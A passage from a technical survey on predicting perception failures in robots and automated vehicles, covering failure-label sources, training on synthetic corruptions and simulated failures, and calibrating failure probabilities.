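**Repeated observations.** The Beta update treats observations at a location as independent given the success rate. Suppose the detector finds one standing pedestrian in ten successive frames. Counting this as ten successes gives a 0.4% probability that the success rate is below 0.6. Counting it as one success, which is closer to the truth, gives 36%. If wrongly offering autonomy is three times as bad as wrongly denying it, the robot would drive itself in the first case and ask for help in the second.

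The log-odds update has the same weakness. If an edge starts with a 1% failure probability and the image predictor outputs 70% on two drives, the stored probability rises to 99.8%, even if the same harmless reflection caused both warnings.

A robot's performance in one place can also help predict its performance in others. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) plans routes for a planetary rover that covers 150 m a day on its own but only 20 m when people have to guide it. The planner assumes that the chance of autonomy failing rises or falls steadily with a measure of the terrain, though the exact relationship is unknown. Each stretch the rover tries therefore improves the estimates for similar stretches it has not reached.

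### Route and fleet memory since 2025

The most direct recent test of place records is in visual place recognition, which finds the stored image that shows the robot's current location. *Automatic Map Density Selection for Locally-Performant Visual Place Recognition* (Hussaini, Fischer and Milford, 2026) used two earlier drives along a route to predict how well recognition would work in each segment on a third drive. It used the predictions to store as few images as possible while meeting a target, such as 80% correct matches in at least 60% of segments. The data came from a railway in Norway and streets in Oxford, in different seasons or weather.

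A plain table of results from the earlier drives did as well as a learned predictor, with both meeting the standard in 98% of settings. The learned predictor's 98% includes eight settings out of 100 in which no choice of map could have met the target.

The record was better at predicting how much of the route would work than which parts would. When Hussaini and colleagues used one image spacing for the whole route, errors in individual segments partly cancelled out. When they chose the spacing separately for each segment, the success rate fell to 79%, or to 92% with the same total number of images. A robot deciding whether to trust its perception at the next junction needs the prediction for that segment. Route averages can also mislead. In one test on the railway, 92% of matches were correct on average, but only 1% of segments had no errors.

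A fleet can also check perception as it happens. In *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026), connected vehicles share their detections, and the system looks for contradictions, such as one vehicle missing a car that another reports. It calculates reliability separately for each part of the scene. This can reveal an error at a place with no record of past performance, but only where the vehicles' views overlap.

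Other researchers feed stored information about a place into the primary network to make it more accurate. *Compressed Map Priors for 3D Perception* (Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2026) stores learned features from earlier drives in 32 kilobytes per square kilometre and combines them with the live camera features. This raised average precision by 1 to 4 percentage points in three detectors. Zhou and Krähenbühl hid random parts of the stored information during training so that the detectors would still work in unfamiliar places.

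An outdated memory can cause a perception failure in a network that relies on it. *PriorEye* (2026) tested a related problem by giving a driving model visual memories from a random location 500 m away. It reports that the model coped because it could fall back on a second, persistent memory.

A network can also memorise places in its weights, without a separate map. *Driving on Memory* (2026) notes that researchers have documented this in networks that draw road maps from camera images. Such a network could have an excellent record on familiar streets and still miss a change to one of them. But the effect is not universal. In the same study, the overall benchmark scores of driving models rose slightly when the test locations were removed from their training data.

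## Where failure labels come from

Engineers who train a failure predictor need every recorded output of the primary network labeled as right or wrong. Labeling requires a definition of failure and a reference answer to compare each output with. Mistakes in either carry over to the predictor. If a missed pedestrian is labeled "success", training lowers the predictor's failure score for similar scenes.

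### What counts as a failure

The most detailed labels mark individual pixels. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, compared a segmentation network's output with human labels and trained a second network to predict which pixels the first had misclassified. For a depth network, Rabiee and Biswas counted a pixel as a failure if its estimated depth was off by more than 1 m.

A robot usually needs one decision per image, and averaging over pixels can hide a dangerous error. A pedestrian who appears 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels high covers at most 1,000 of the 576,000 pixels in a 960-by-600 image. A network that labels the pedestrian as road and every other pixel correctly still has 99.8% pixel accuracy.

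Mean average precision has a similar weakness because it averages over classes. Suppose a detector finds all nine cars in a frame but misses the only pedestrian. Its average precision is 1 for cars and 0 for pedestrians, so the mean is 0.5. With a failure threshold of 0.4, the frame would count as a success. If the frame has five pedestrians and the detector misses one, the mean is about 0.9.

Keser and Knoll avoid this by labelling a frame as a failure if any object lacks a detection of the same class that overlaps it by at least 0.5. But missing a parked car 80 m away then affects the label as much as missing a pedestrian directly ahead. The rule also ignores false detections, so a frame can count as a success even if it contains a ghost object that would make the car brake hard.

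Other labels depend on whether an error would change the robot's plan. Daftry and colleagues, for example, used the share of correctly classified flight paths. These labels reflect the actual danger most closely, but they apply to only one robot and one planner. An error that is harmless to a narrow robot may send a wider one into a wall, so engineers have to recompute the labels when the robot changes.

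### Human annotation

When people supply the reference answers, the primary network should not have trained on the images used to label failures, because it makes fewer errors on images it trained on. Keser and Knoll trained their detectors on 60% of KITTI's 7,481 labelled driving images, recorded failures on another 20% to train the predictor, and tested the predictor on the rest. The predictor therefore had only about 1,500 training images.

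Human annotators also miss objects. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) found that at least 18% of pedestrian annotations in KITTI were missing or inaccurate. Each corrected box took almost four minutes of human work, including the checks.

How many annotations a dataset is missing depends on which objects matter. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate four datasets, with at least 11 annotators judging each object. In KITTI, the number of missing boxes was 57.4% of the number of original annotations. The figure was 2.4% for objects at least 40 pixels high whose class the annotators largely agreed on. Many of the other objects were small, or in regions that KITTI's creators had deliberately left unlabelled. The new annotations still missed 11.6% of the objects that experts found.

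If the annotators leave out a pedestrian whom the detector finds, a label based on average precision wrongly counts the detection as false. If the detector also misses the pedestrian, the label wrongly counts a success. Keser and Knoll suggest that missing annotations explain some of their predictor's false alarms, and give examples where the detector found unlabelled vehicles and a bicycle. However, adding those annotations would not make the alarms correct, because the detector did not miss these objects.

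Software can help find annotation errors, but the best methods in the 2025 study still missed up to 66% of them. All the methods tested search a detector's predicted boxes for objects the annotators missed, so they cannot find objects that the detector missed too.

### A better sensor

Surrogate ground truth is an estimate from a better sensor or a slower method that takes the place of human labels. Daftry and colleagues used a stereo camera for this, and Gurău and colleagues used lidar. *IVOA*, short for "introspective vision for obstacle avoidance", uses a Kinect, which measures depth with infrared light, to label the errors of a pair of ordinary cameras. The procedure is:

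1. Choose a grid of points on the ground in front of the robot.
2. Use the stereo cameras to check whether the area within 10 cm of each point is free of obstacles, then repeat the check with the Kinect.
3. Find each point in the left camera's image and cut out a patch of 100 by 100 pixels.
4. Compare the two checks and give the patch one of four labels.

| Stereo cameras | Kinect | Label |
|---|---|---|
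| Free | Free | Correctly free |
| Obstacle | Free | False obstacle |
| Free | Obstacle | Missed obstacle |
| Obstacle | Obstacle | Correct obstacle |

A disagreement about a point can change which paths the robot may take, so these labels approximate whether an error would change the robot's plan. They also show where the error is in the image and whether it could cause a needless stop or a collision. A convolutional network learned to predict the four labels from the image patches alone, so only a few robots in a fleet need the extra sensor.

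The researchers drove a small wheeled robot for 1.4 km, indoors and outdoors, and collected about 120,000 frames and 6 million patches. The robot moved only about 1 cm between frames, so the data are much less varied than these numbers suggest. The researchers kept whole drives together when they split the data into training and test sets.

The predictor also estimated its own uncertainty by running 20 times with dropout. Its average accuracy over the four classes was about 90% on all patches and more than 96% on the 70% of patches where it was most certain. The robot would still need a fallback for the other 30%. The average gives rare and common classes equal weight, so it does not measure what share of alarms would be correct.

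Most of the predicted errors came from reflections and glare, or from dark edges at the bottom of walls. The team repeated the training with a second stereo method. Both methods mistook a reflection on the floor for an obstacle, but only the first missed a wall without texture. The two predictors correctly reproduced this difference, which suggests that each had learned the errors of its own method and not just which images look difficult.

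Strong sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, which limited where the robot could collect labels. The outdoor data therefore leave out bright sun, when glare is also more likely to affect ordinary cameras.

### Later estimates that correct earlier ones

In 2023, Rabiee and Biswas generalised this approach with a predictor that learns a distribution of error sizes instead of a yes-or-no label. Serious failures are rare in a well-developed system, but small errors are common and often have the same causes. For example, a robot's moving shadow can produce bad measurements in many frames without causing the robot to lose track of its position, because the rest of the image is still reliable. The predictor can learn from these frames before the shadow fills most of the image.

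They also describe two ways to obtain an error $e_t$ without human labels:

$$e_t \approx \hat{x}_t - \hat{x}'_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad e_t \approx \hat{x}_t - H(\hat{x}_{s \mid t})$$

Failure labels can come from two checks. The first compares the robot's estimate $\hat{x}_t$ with the estimate $\hat{x}'_t$ from a better sensor or a slower method. The second requires the robot's estimates to be consistent over time. It uses $\hat{x}_{s \mid t}$, the robot's revised estimate of an earlier state based on everything it has recorded up to time $t$, and a function $H$ that calculates what that revised estimate implies for the present.

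Rabiee and Biswas applied the second method to simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a map and finds its own position in it. SLAM software tracks features, such as the corner of a window, across many images. After several views, the software has a good estimate of the corner's position in space and can calculate where it should appear in the current image. The error is the distance in pixels between this calculated position and the point where the software matched the corner. Rabiee and Biswas trained a network to predict this error for every part of an image.

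The robot used these predictions to give unreliable features less influence. Normally, a feature's influence on the calculated position increases with the square of its error, but beyond a limit $\theta$ it increases only in proportion to the error. For a predicted error $c$ between 0 and 1, the limit is

$$\theta = \frac{1-c}{1+c}\,\theta_{\max}$$

A feature with $c = 0$ keeps the full limit, and one with $c = 0.5$ gets a third of it.

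On more than 7 km of drives around a university campus, the average distance between tracking failures rose from 357 to 621 m, and the error in estimated movement fell from 9.20% to 5.85%. On KITTI, where the original software already worked well, the average error in estimated movement stayed at 0.77%. On two simulated routes with fast turns, tracking failed more often than before because too few features remained after the robot rejected the unreliable ones.

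Consistency over time can be misleading if the robot's estimate of its own motion is wrong, because the calculated feature positions depend on that estimate. Rabiee and Biswas therefore checked the estimate against a lidar-based SLAM system when collecting training data. The check makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes the moments when visual SLAM was most wrong.

### Comparison with dropout and ensembles

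Rabiee and Biswas also compared their method with Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble on a neural network that estimates depth from stereo images. They used a driving simulator, which provides the exact depth of every pixel, so label noise did not affect the comparison. They tested in the simulated city used for training and in a neighbourhood left out of training.

| Method | Recall, city | F1, city | Recall, neighbourhood | F1, neighbourhood | Time |
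|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictor | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 17 ms |
| Ensemble of three | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 245 ms |
| Dropout, three runs | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 245 ms |

The recall here must be an average of the share of failures flagged and the share of good pixels left unflagged, because an untuned version of dropout flagged almost no failures and still had a recall of 0.50. Readers therefore cannot calculate the miss rate from it.

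The ensemble had the best F1 score in both places, even with three networks instead of the usual five. Rabiee and Biswas emphasise that the separate predictor had a better negative log-likelihood. But all the published values are below zero, which is impossible with yes-or-no labels, so this result is hard to interpret.

The separate predictor's clearest advantage is speed, although the difference is smaller than the table suggests. The ensemble's 245 ms probably includes producing the depth estimate, which takes about 80 ms with a single network. A fairer comparison is then about 100 ms for the single network and predictor together, against 245 ms for the ensemble. The predictor might also have done better with other training data, since it learned from the depth network's errors on the same images used to train that network.

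### Disagreement between two views

A detector sometimes finds a car in one image and misses it in the next, although the car has hardly moved. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, used such inconsistencies to find missed cars without human labels on the new data. Their system made two checks:

- A tracker followed each detected car into the next frames. If the detector then found nothing at the tracked position, the system recorded a possible miss.
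- The system used stereo depth to shift each detection from the right camera's image to the left one. If the detector had found nothing there, this too was a possible miss.

A disagreement does not show which output is wrong. The tracker may have drifted, or the detector may have reported a car that wasn't there in one image. The team therefore trained a classifier to separate real misses from false ones using simple features, such as the box's size and its overlap with other boxes. The training labels came from a video game, where the positions of all cars are known.

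With the tracker, the classifier raised the average precision for finding misses on KITTI from 0.65 to 0.87 for the weakest detector and from 0.87 to 0.94 for the strongest. These scores cover only possible misses that one of the checks flagged. If the detector misses a car in every image, there is no disagreement and the system records nothing.

The overlap between the checks gives a rough estimate of how many misses neither found. For the strongest detector, the tracker found 1,335 errors and the stereo check found 1,509, but only 493 of these were found by both. If all were real and the checks were independent, there would be about 4,100 missed cars, of which the checks found 2,351. False reports make this estimate too high, and cars that neither check can find make it too low. Still, it would be unsafe to label every frame without a disagreement as a success.

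### Takeovers

Test drives of automated cars produce another kind of label. When a safety driver takes control, or the car's own safety system returns control to the driver, the recording shows a situation the driving system apparently could not handle. The driver has to be there anyway, so these labels take almost no extra work to collect.

Kuhn worked with 2,549 takeovers from six months of BMW test drives around Munich. He used the ten seconds before each takeover as examples of failure, and an equal number of ten-second sequences from uninterrupted driving as examples of success. Separate networks learned to distinguish the two from different inputs:

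| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speed, steering and acceleration | 78.8% |
| Planned path | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three | 89.1% |

Seven seconds before a takeover, the combined predictor still caught over 86% of failures, with a false alarm rate below 15%. But half of the test sequences were failures. At these rates, if only one in 100 sequences ended in a takeover, about 95% of the alarms would be false.

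The cars were noticeably faster on average in the uninterrupted sequences, so some of the predictor's accuracy may also come from distinguishing open roads from slow, complicated traffic. Choosing uninterrupted sequences with the same places and speeds as the interrupted ones would test this.

A takeover is also a poor label for a perception failure, because the planner may have caused it or the driver may have been cautious. As Kuhn notes, not every takeover prevented a crash. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) cites research that found one accident for every 178 takeovers. If the takeovers are automatic, a predictor trained on them partly learns to imitate a safety system the car already has.

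Comparing the car's intended actions with a human driver's gives a label for every moment, without waiting for a takeover. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) trained a predictor on the differences between a driving model's manoeuvres and those of people. However, a large difference does not always mean a failure, because slowing down for a cyclist and safely passing can both be right.

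### When good outputs get failure labels

A reference that is usually right can still produce many false failure labels, because real failures are rare. Suppose the primary network fails on 2% of 10,000 frames. The reference correctly labels all 200 failures, but it also labels 1% of the 9,800 good frames as failures, which adds 98 false labels. About a third of the 298 failure labels are false. If engineers improve the network so that it fails on only 0.5% of frames, and the reference's error rates stay the same, there are 50 true failure labels and about 100 false ones.

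Such labels also distort the test results. A predictor that flags exactly the 200 real failures would appear to miss a third of the labeled failures.

Random mistakes do less damage to training than these numbers suggest. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the network is wrong on image $x$. If the reference marks a share $r$ of real failures and a share $q$ of good outputs, the probability of a failure label is

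$$r\,p(x) + q\,(1-p(x)) = q + (r-q)\,p(x)$$

This increases with $p(x)$ as long as $r$ is greater than $q$. With enough data, a predictor can therefore still rank images correctly, although its probabilities will be wrong. In the example, an image on which the network never fails would get a failure probability of 1%.

The argument does not hold if $q$ depends on the image. If the reference is a depth sensor that gives false readings in sunlight, many good outputs there will be labeled as failures. The predictor will then learn to predict failure in sunlight, which is the reference's error and not the network's. People can correct this with fairly little work by checking only the frames labeled as failures, 298 out of 10,000 in the example.

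### When the reference misses the same object

A more dangerous error occurs when the network and the reference are wrong in the same way. If the stereo cameras match features on the wall behind the glass door, and the Kinect's infrared light passes through the glass, both measure the space as free. IVOA's procedure then labels the patch "correctly free". Every such door in the training data trains the predictor to treat this kind of scene as safe, and collecting more data in the same way reinforces the mistake.

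Testing with the same reference does not expose the problem. Suppose 50 of the 200 real failures involve glass that the reference also misses. If the predictor catches 135 of the other 150 failures and none of the 50, its measured miss rate is 10% (15 of 150), but its true miss rate is 32.5% (65 of 200).

The most direct remedy is a reference that works on a different physical principle, such as an ultrasonic sensor, which can detect glass. Rabiee and Biswas suggest that a slow offline reconstruction from the same camera images could be used instead of a better sensor. This can correct errors caused by limited computing time, but may not help when the images lack the necessary information.

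Checking success labels by hand takes much more work than checking failure labels, because the false successes are spread among thousands of true ones. If people check 600 randomly chosen success labels and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of all the success labels are wrong. With the roughly 9,700 success labels in the earlier example, that would still allow almost 50 unrecorded failures, about as many as the glass doors caused. Checkers also need more than the camera image, since a pedestrian that the network misses in the dark may be invisible to them too.

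## Training on synthetic corruptions and simulated failures

As the primary network improves, a failure predictor has fewer failures to learn from. Suppose a driving network has one serious perception failure every 100 km. Collecting 1,000 examples takes 100,000 km of driving, and making the network ten times as reliable raises this to a million km. Nobody can safely collect the most dangerous failures, such as missing a pedestrian at close range. Engineers therefore create failures by corrupting ordinary photographs, rendering scenes in a simulator, or searching for scenes that make the network fail.

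### Corrupting photographs

Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, trained a monitor for a small person detector, YOLOv10-Nano. The procedure was:

1. Take photographs in which annotators have already marked the people. The team used 7,836 from COCO for training and others for validation and testing.
2. Corrupt each photograph with 17 effects, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at three levels of severity. With the original, this gives 52 versions. The effects do not move anyone in the picture, so the annotations still apply.
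3. Run the detector on every version, with its weights frozen, and compare its boxes with the annotations.
4. Turn the errors into a training label.
5. Train a small network to predict the label from the detector's activations for a single image, without telling it which corruption the image contains.

Becker and colleagues created the labels by pooling all images with the same type of corruption and calculating the detector's recall, precision and false detections at every confidence threshold. The monitor's predicted precision-recall curves were off by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.128 for a baseline that always predicts the average curve.

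A robot could use these predictions to accept less confident detections when the image is poor. In the tests, this raised the average F1 score across all conditions from 0.641 to 0.660. The detector found 57% of people instead of 51%, but made more than twice as many false detections. A single lower confidence threshold for all images reached 0.654, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not require a monitor.

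Pooling the errors gives every photograph with the same type of corruption the same label, even if the detector finds everyone in one and nobody in the next. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor therefore estimates the effect of a condition, not the detector's performance on an individual image. To train a failure alarm, engineers would label each corrupted image by the errors the detector made on that image, such as missing a person.

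### Learning the corruption instead of the failure

Even with a separate label for each image, a predictor can score well just by recognising the corruption. Suppose a network fails on 5% of clean images and 60% of foggy ones, and the test set contains 1,000 of each. A predictor that flags every foggy image and no clean one catches 600 of the 650 failures, and its AUROC is 0.81. But it also flags the 400 foggy images that the network processes correctly, and it misses all 50 failures on clean images. On a drive with fog in 1% of frames, it would miss 89% of failures.

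The first test is therefore whether the predictor accepts corrupted images that the network still gets right. Hatfalvi (2022), in *Introspective Perception through Identifying Blur, Light Direction, and Angle-of-View*, built a system that failed this test. Its primary network decided whether a robot could remove a block from a pile without disturbing the others, and the system treated any detected blur as a failure. It rejected all 21 motion-blurred test cases, although the network was right on 17 of them. The image-statistics check that Dario and colleagues tested on runways had the same problem with mild camera noise.

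The predictor must also catch errors on clean images, which a monitor that only measures image quality cannot do. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) trained such a monitor without failure labels. It separated clean from corrupted images with an AUROC of 0.89 at the mildest severity and 0.97 at the strongest. They present its score as a warning about imaging conditions, and note that a detector may succeed on a degraded image or fail on a clean one.

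Poor image quality makes failures more likely, so it is useful evidence for predicting them. In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026), pedestrian detectors missed more people as quality fell, although most of their detections were correct. Adapting the system to the estimated quality improved recall on 377 images and reduced precision on 25.

Engineers can test whether a predictor has learned more than this by calculating its AUROC separately for clean images and for each corruption at each severity. The fog predictor would have an AUROC of 0.5 in every group, because it gives all the images in a group the same score.

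### Corruptions absent from training

A sound test also includes corruptions that were absent from the predictor's training data. All versions of a photograph have to be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the predictor can memorise which scenes are difficult.

Holding out severities tests whether the predictor can handle a familiar corruption at a new strength. When Becker and colleagues trained their curve-predicting monitor on severities 3 and 5 and tested it on 4, its average error was 0.085, compared with 0.044 on familiar conditions and 0.128 for the average curve. With severities 1, 3 and 5 in training, the error on 2 and 4 was 0.060. The held-out severities all lie between ones used in training, so neither test measures how the monitor handles corruption stronger than any in its training data.

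Names alone are not enough to decide which corruptions to hold out from training. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compares two implementations of "Gaussian blur" from different benchmarks. Effects with different names can also be similar, so removing only one kind of blur from training may leave a close substitute. Removing all kinds of blur makes the test stricter.

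A predictor's success on one held-out family of corruptions is weak evidence that it will succeed on others. In the study with 17 effects, Becker and colleagues found that family membership was a poor predictor of whether two corruptions affected the detector similarly. They also warn that their monitors can do worse than the average curve on conditions far from the training data. It is therefore better to report results for each held-out type separately, since an average can hide the one on which the predictor fails.

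Real conditions often combine effects, such as darkness and motion blur. On 650 new combinations of corruptions, a monitor that predicted the curves directly had a slightly lower average error than one that matched the image to stored conditions. The matching method was more accurate on 54% of the combinations, but it made more large errors, which raised its average.

### Searching a simulator for failures

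A simulator can render dangerous scenes safely and provides the exact position of every object. But if failures are rare, few randomly chosen scenes will contain one. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) introduced a more systematic search, which calculates which starting states will lead a robot somewhere unsafe.

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, used this approach to train a failure predictor for a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. The primary network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance $p$ from the centreline, and a controller steers it back towards the line. On one runway, the aircraft fails if it gets 10 m from the centreline. For a starting state $x$ and environment $d$, such as a clear morning,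 the value

$$V(x,d) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le 10\,\mathrm{s}} \big(10 - |p(\tau)|\big)$$

is the smallest margin left during the next ten seconds. If the aircraft drifts at most 8 m from the centreline, $V$ is 2 and the first image gets the label "safe". If it reaches 11 m, $V$ is −1 and the label is "failure".

Simulating a million of these journeys would have taken about 70 days. Chakraborty and colleagues instead rendered one image for each sampled state and recorded the resulting steering command. A neural network then learned $V$ from the relationship between neighbouring states, since a state is unsafe if its command leads to another unsafe state. The whole process took about 15 hours. The labels are approximate because a network learned $V$, and the predictor made most of its mistakes near the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

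The labels also differed from those based on the size of the perception error. The controller corrected some large errors before they became dangerous, while some small errors eventually took the aircraft off the runway.

The team trained the predictor on 240,000 images of three runways in the morning and at night, then tested it in the evening on those runways and two new ones. On the new runway in Newark, it missed 3% to 5% of failures. On the one in San Francisco, it missed less than 1% of failures but misclassified 15% to 18% of all images, and almost all of these errors were false alarms. It also did badly on failures caused by yellow lines on a test runway, because none of the training runways had yellow lines.

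This predictor had learned more than which images were dark. The primary network sometimes mistook a bright marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and at night it could steer correctly because the marking was hard to see. In one case, the predictor flagged a view by day but correctly accepted it at night, when lights along the centreline helped the network. A monitor of image quality would probably have accepted the day view and flagged the night one.

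However, the labels also include failures that perception did not cause. If the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, it leaves the runway even with perfect perception. The predictor may therefore get some of its accuracy from recognising the runway's edge. Engineers could repeat the search using the aircraft's true position and remove the states that still fail, leaving only the failures due to perception.

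When the team used the alarm to slow the aircraft, the share of starting states that led off the runway fell from 25.8% to 14.8%.

### From synthetic to real failures

Synthetic corruptions resemble some real conditions much better than others. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested segmentation networks trained on clear street scenes. They measured each network's accuracy under 15 synthetic corruptions and on real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlations across networks were:

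| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are reliable for comparing networks overall. This only indirectly supports training failure predictors on them. A high correlation means that the networks that cope best with synthetic snow also cope best with real snow, but a network could still fail on different images under synthetic snow than under real snow.

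The image-quality monitor that Becker and colleagues trained without failure labels was also weaker on real weather. On one driving dataset, its AUROC for separating bad weather from normal conditions was 0.69 for heavy snow, 0.77 for dense fog and 0.79 for heavy rain. Adding synthetic weather to its training raised these figures to 0.72, 0.82 and 0.87.

A predictor may transfer better if it does not depend on how the images look. For example, Ramanagopal and colleagues trained a missed-car classifier on a video game, using features of the bounding boxes instead of the pixels. In five of six tests, its average precision was at least as high on real KITTI images as on game images, partly because the KITTI evaluation leaves out many small and hidden cars. The detectors had also been trained only on game images, so they missed many real cars. A detector trained on real images would probably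 make fewer and different mistakes, which might be harder for the classifier to recognise.

Studies of robot arms also provide evidence about transfer, although their monitors predict task failures rather than perception failures. In *I-FailSense* (2025), a monitor trained entirely in simulation missed many failures in real recordings. It did best when its final layers were trained only on real failures and the rest of the model kept what it had learned in simulation.

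Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026), in *FailureGen*, added synthetic failures to real ones. They took the robot's motion from a recorded failure, such as dropping a reel, and used a video-generating model to show what might happen if the robot moved that way in another scene. Six of the 75 clips they selected showed a different failure from the intended one, so they labelled each clip by what it showed.

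The team trained one monitor on 66 real recordings and another on the same recordings plus the 75 clips, then tested both on a separate session of real recordings. The monitor trained with the clips detected 33 of the 36 failures, compared with 28 for the other, and raised false alarms on none of the 41 successful attempts, compared with 5. The test is small, but it suggests that synthetic failures can help even when some real ones are available.

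### Predictors for named causes

A predictor that identifies the cause of a problem can help the robot fix it. The robot can slow down if the image has motion blur, or turn on a light if it is underexposed. Hatfalvi trained a network to recognise motion blur, poor focus, overexposure and underexposure in each part of an image. To create synthetic exposure errors, Hatfalvi changed each pixel value $I$ to

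$$I' = \alpha I + \beta$$

and limited the result to between 0 and 255. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 50$, for example, all pixels above 102 become pure white and lose their detail.

On public photographs, training with synthetic exposure errors and training with real ones both gave 86% accuracy. A model trained on both recognised 97% of overexposed pixels and 94% of underexposed ones. On images from the robot's own camera, the same model recognised only 20% of overexposed pixels and 2% of underexposed ones. Retraining on images from this camera raised overall accuracy to 90.3% with real exposure errors and 85.0% with synthetic ones. Using the robot's own camera and scenes therefore mattered more than whether the exposure errors were real.

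Hatfalvi also trained a failure predictor on the block-removal network's actual errors under three light directions and from three camera angles. The predictor was right on 87.1% of cases from a light direction left out of training and 82.2% of cases from a camera angle left out, but the same piles of blocks had appeared in training. On new piles, its balanced accuracy, which gives failures and successes equal weight, was 76.5% for the unseen light direction and 42.2% for the unseen angle. Guessing would give 50%. These tests contained only a few dozen cases.

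Light direction also explained the failures poorly. The block-removal network failed on 42% to 43% of cases under each of the three directions, so even a perfect light-direction detector would barely have helped predict its errors.

### How often failures occur

Engineers choose how many failures a synthetic dataset contains, so it cannot show how often robots fail in real use. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated about 62,000 robot grasp attempts, deliberately shifting or mistiming many of them. About 22% of the attempts involved a failure, but that share depends on the changes they chose.

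The difference can make a predictor look much more useful than it is. As with the takeover predictor, whose test data were half failures, most alarms may be false in real use even if nearly all are correct on the synthetic images. Any failure probabilities it outputs will also be too high until engineers correct them with data from real operation.

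## Turning scores into calibrated probabilities and bounds

A failure predictor can rank frames well and still output the wrong probabilities. If it outputs 0.8 for frames on which the primary network fails 8% of the time, a robot that weighs the risk of a collision against the cost of stopping will stop too often. A predicted failure probability $\hat p$ is calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \hat p = p) = p$$

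If the predicted failure probabilities are calibrated, the network should fail on about 100 of 1,000 frames with a predicted probability of 10%. An error bound is calibrated if its coverage matches its stated level, so a 99% bound should contain the true value in 99% of cases.

A predictor that outputs the overall failure rate for every frame is calibrated but useless, like a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day.

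### Measuring calibration when failures are rare

To draw a reliability diagram, engineers sort frames into bins by predicted probability, then plot the share of failures in each bin against the average prediction. The points of a calibrated predictor lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert f_m - \bar p_m\rvert$$

Here $n$ is the total number of frames, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, $f_m$ is the share of frames in that bin that are failures, and $\bar p_m$ is the bin's average predicted failure probability.

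Rare failures barely affect this average. If the network fails on 2% of frames, a predictor that always outputs 0 has an ECE of only 0.02, although it never predicts a failure. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that the score also hides large relative errors. If a predictor outputs 0.001 where the true rate is 0.01, the gap is only 0.009, but the true risk is ten times the predicted risk.

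Giving every bin the same number of frames does not solve this. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) notes that most bins then still cover only the common class. Another option is to report the largest gap in any bin, but that gap is unstable when a bin contains few frames. If a bin has ten frames and its predicted probability of 50% is correct, a gap of at least 20 percentage points occurs by chance about a third of the time.

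Wide bins also let overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Kumar, Liang and Ma's *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) measured a calibration error of about 0.02 for an image classifier with 15 bins and, using finer bins, found that the true error was at least twice as large. For a failure predictor, listing the predicted rate, observed rate and failure count for each bin is more informative than giving a single average.

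### Recalibrating the scores

Deep networks often need recalibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that a 110-layer classifier was much more confident than it was accurate, while an older five-layer one was well calibrated. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its loss further only by becoming more confident. A failure predictor that is a deep network can become overconfident in the same way.

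The usual remedies fit a simple function to held-out frames and leave the network unchanged. Platt scaling, which engineers used for support vector machines, fits two numbers, one that stretches the scores and one that shifts them. Temperature scaling turns a raw score $z$ into a probability with only one, the temperature $T$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A score of 2.2 corresponds to a failure probability of 90%, which a temperature of 2 reduces to 75%. But a score of 0 stays at 50% at any temperature, so temperature scaling cannot correct a predictor that outputs 50% where the real failure rate is 2%. Platt scaling can, because it also shifts the scores.

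Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Suppose five frames, in order of increasing score, are good, failed, good, failed and failed. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and assigns failure probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. It can fit any increasing shape but needs more data than Platt scaling. It is also risky when there are few failures, because every score below the lowest score of a recorded failure gets a failure probability of exactly 0.

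If a predictor rates a failure as less likely to fail than a good frame, none of these methods reverses that order. They change what a score means, but they don't make a weak predictor better at telling failures from good frames.

### Correcting for the share of failures

Many failure predictors learn from data with far more failures than the robot will encounter. Half of the takeover predictor's examples were failures, for instance. If $\pi$ is the share of failures in training and $\pi'$ the share in use, Bayes' theorem gives the corrected probability $p'$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) states the rule for any number of classes. For two classes, in terms of odds, it is

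$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

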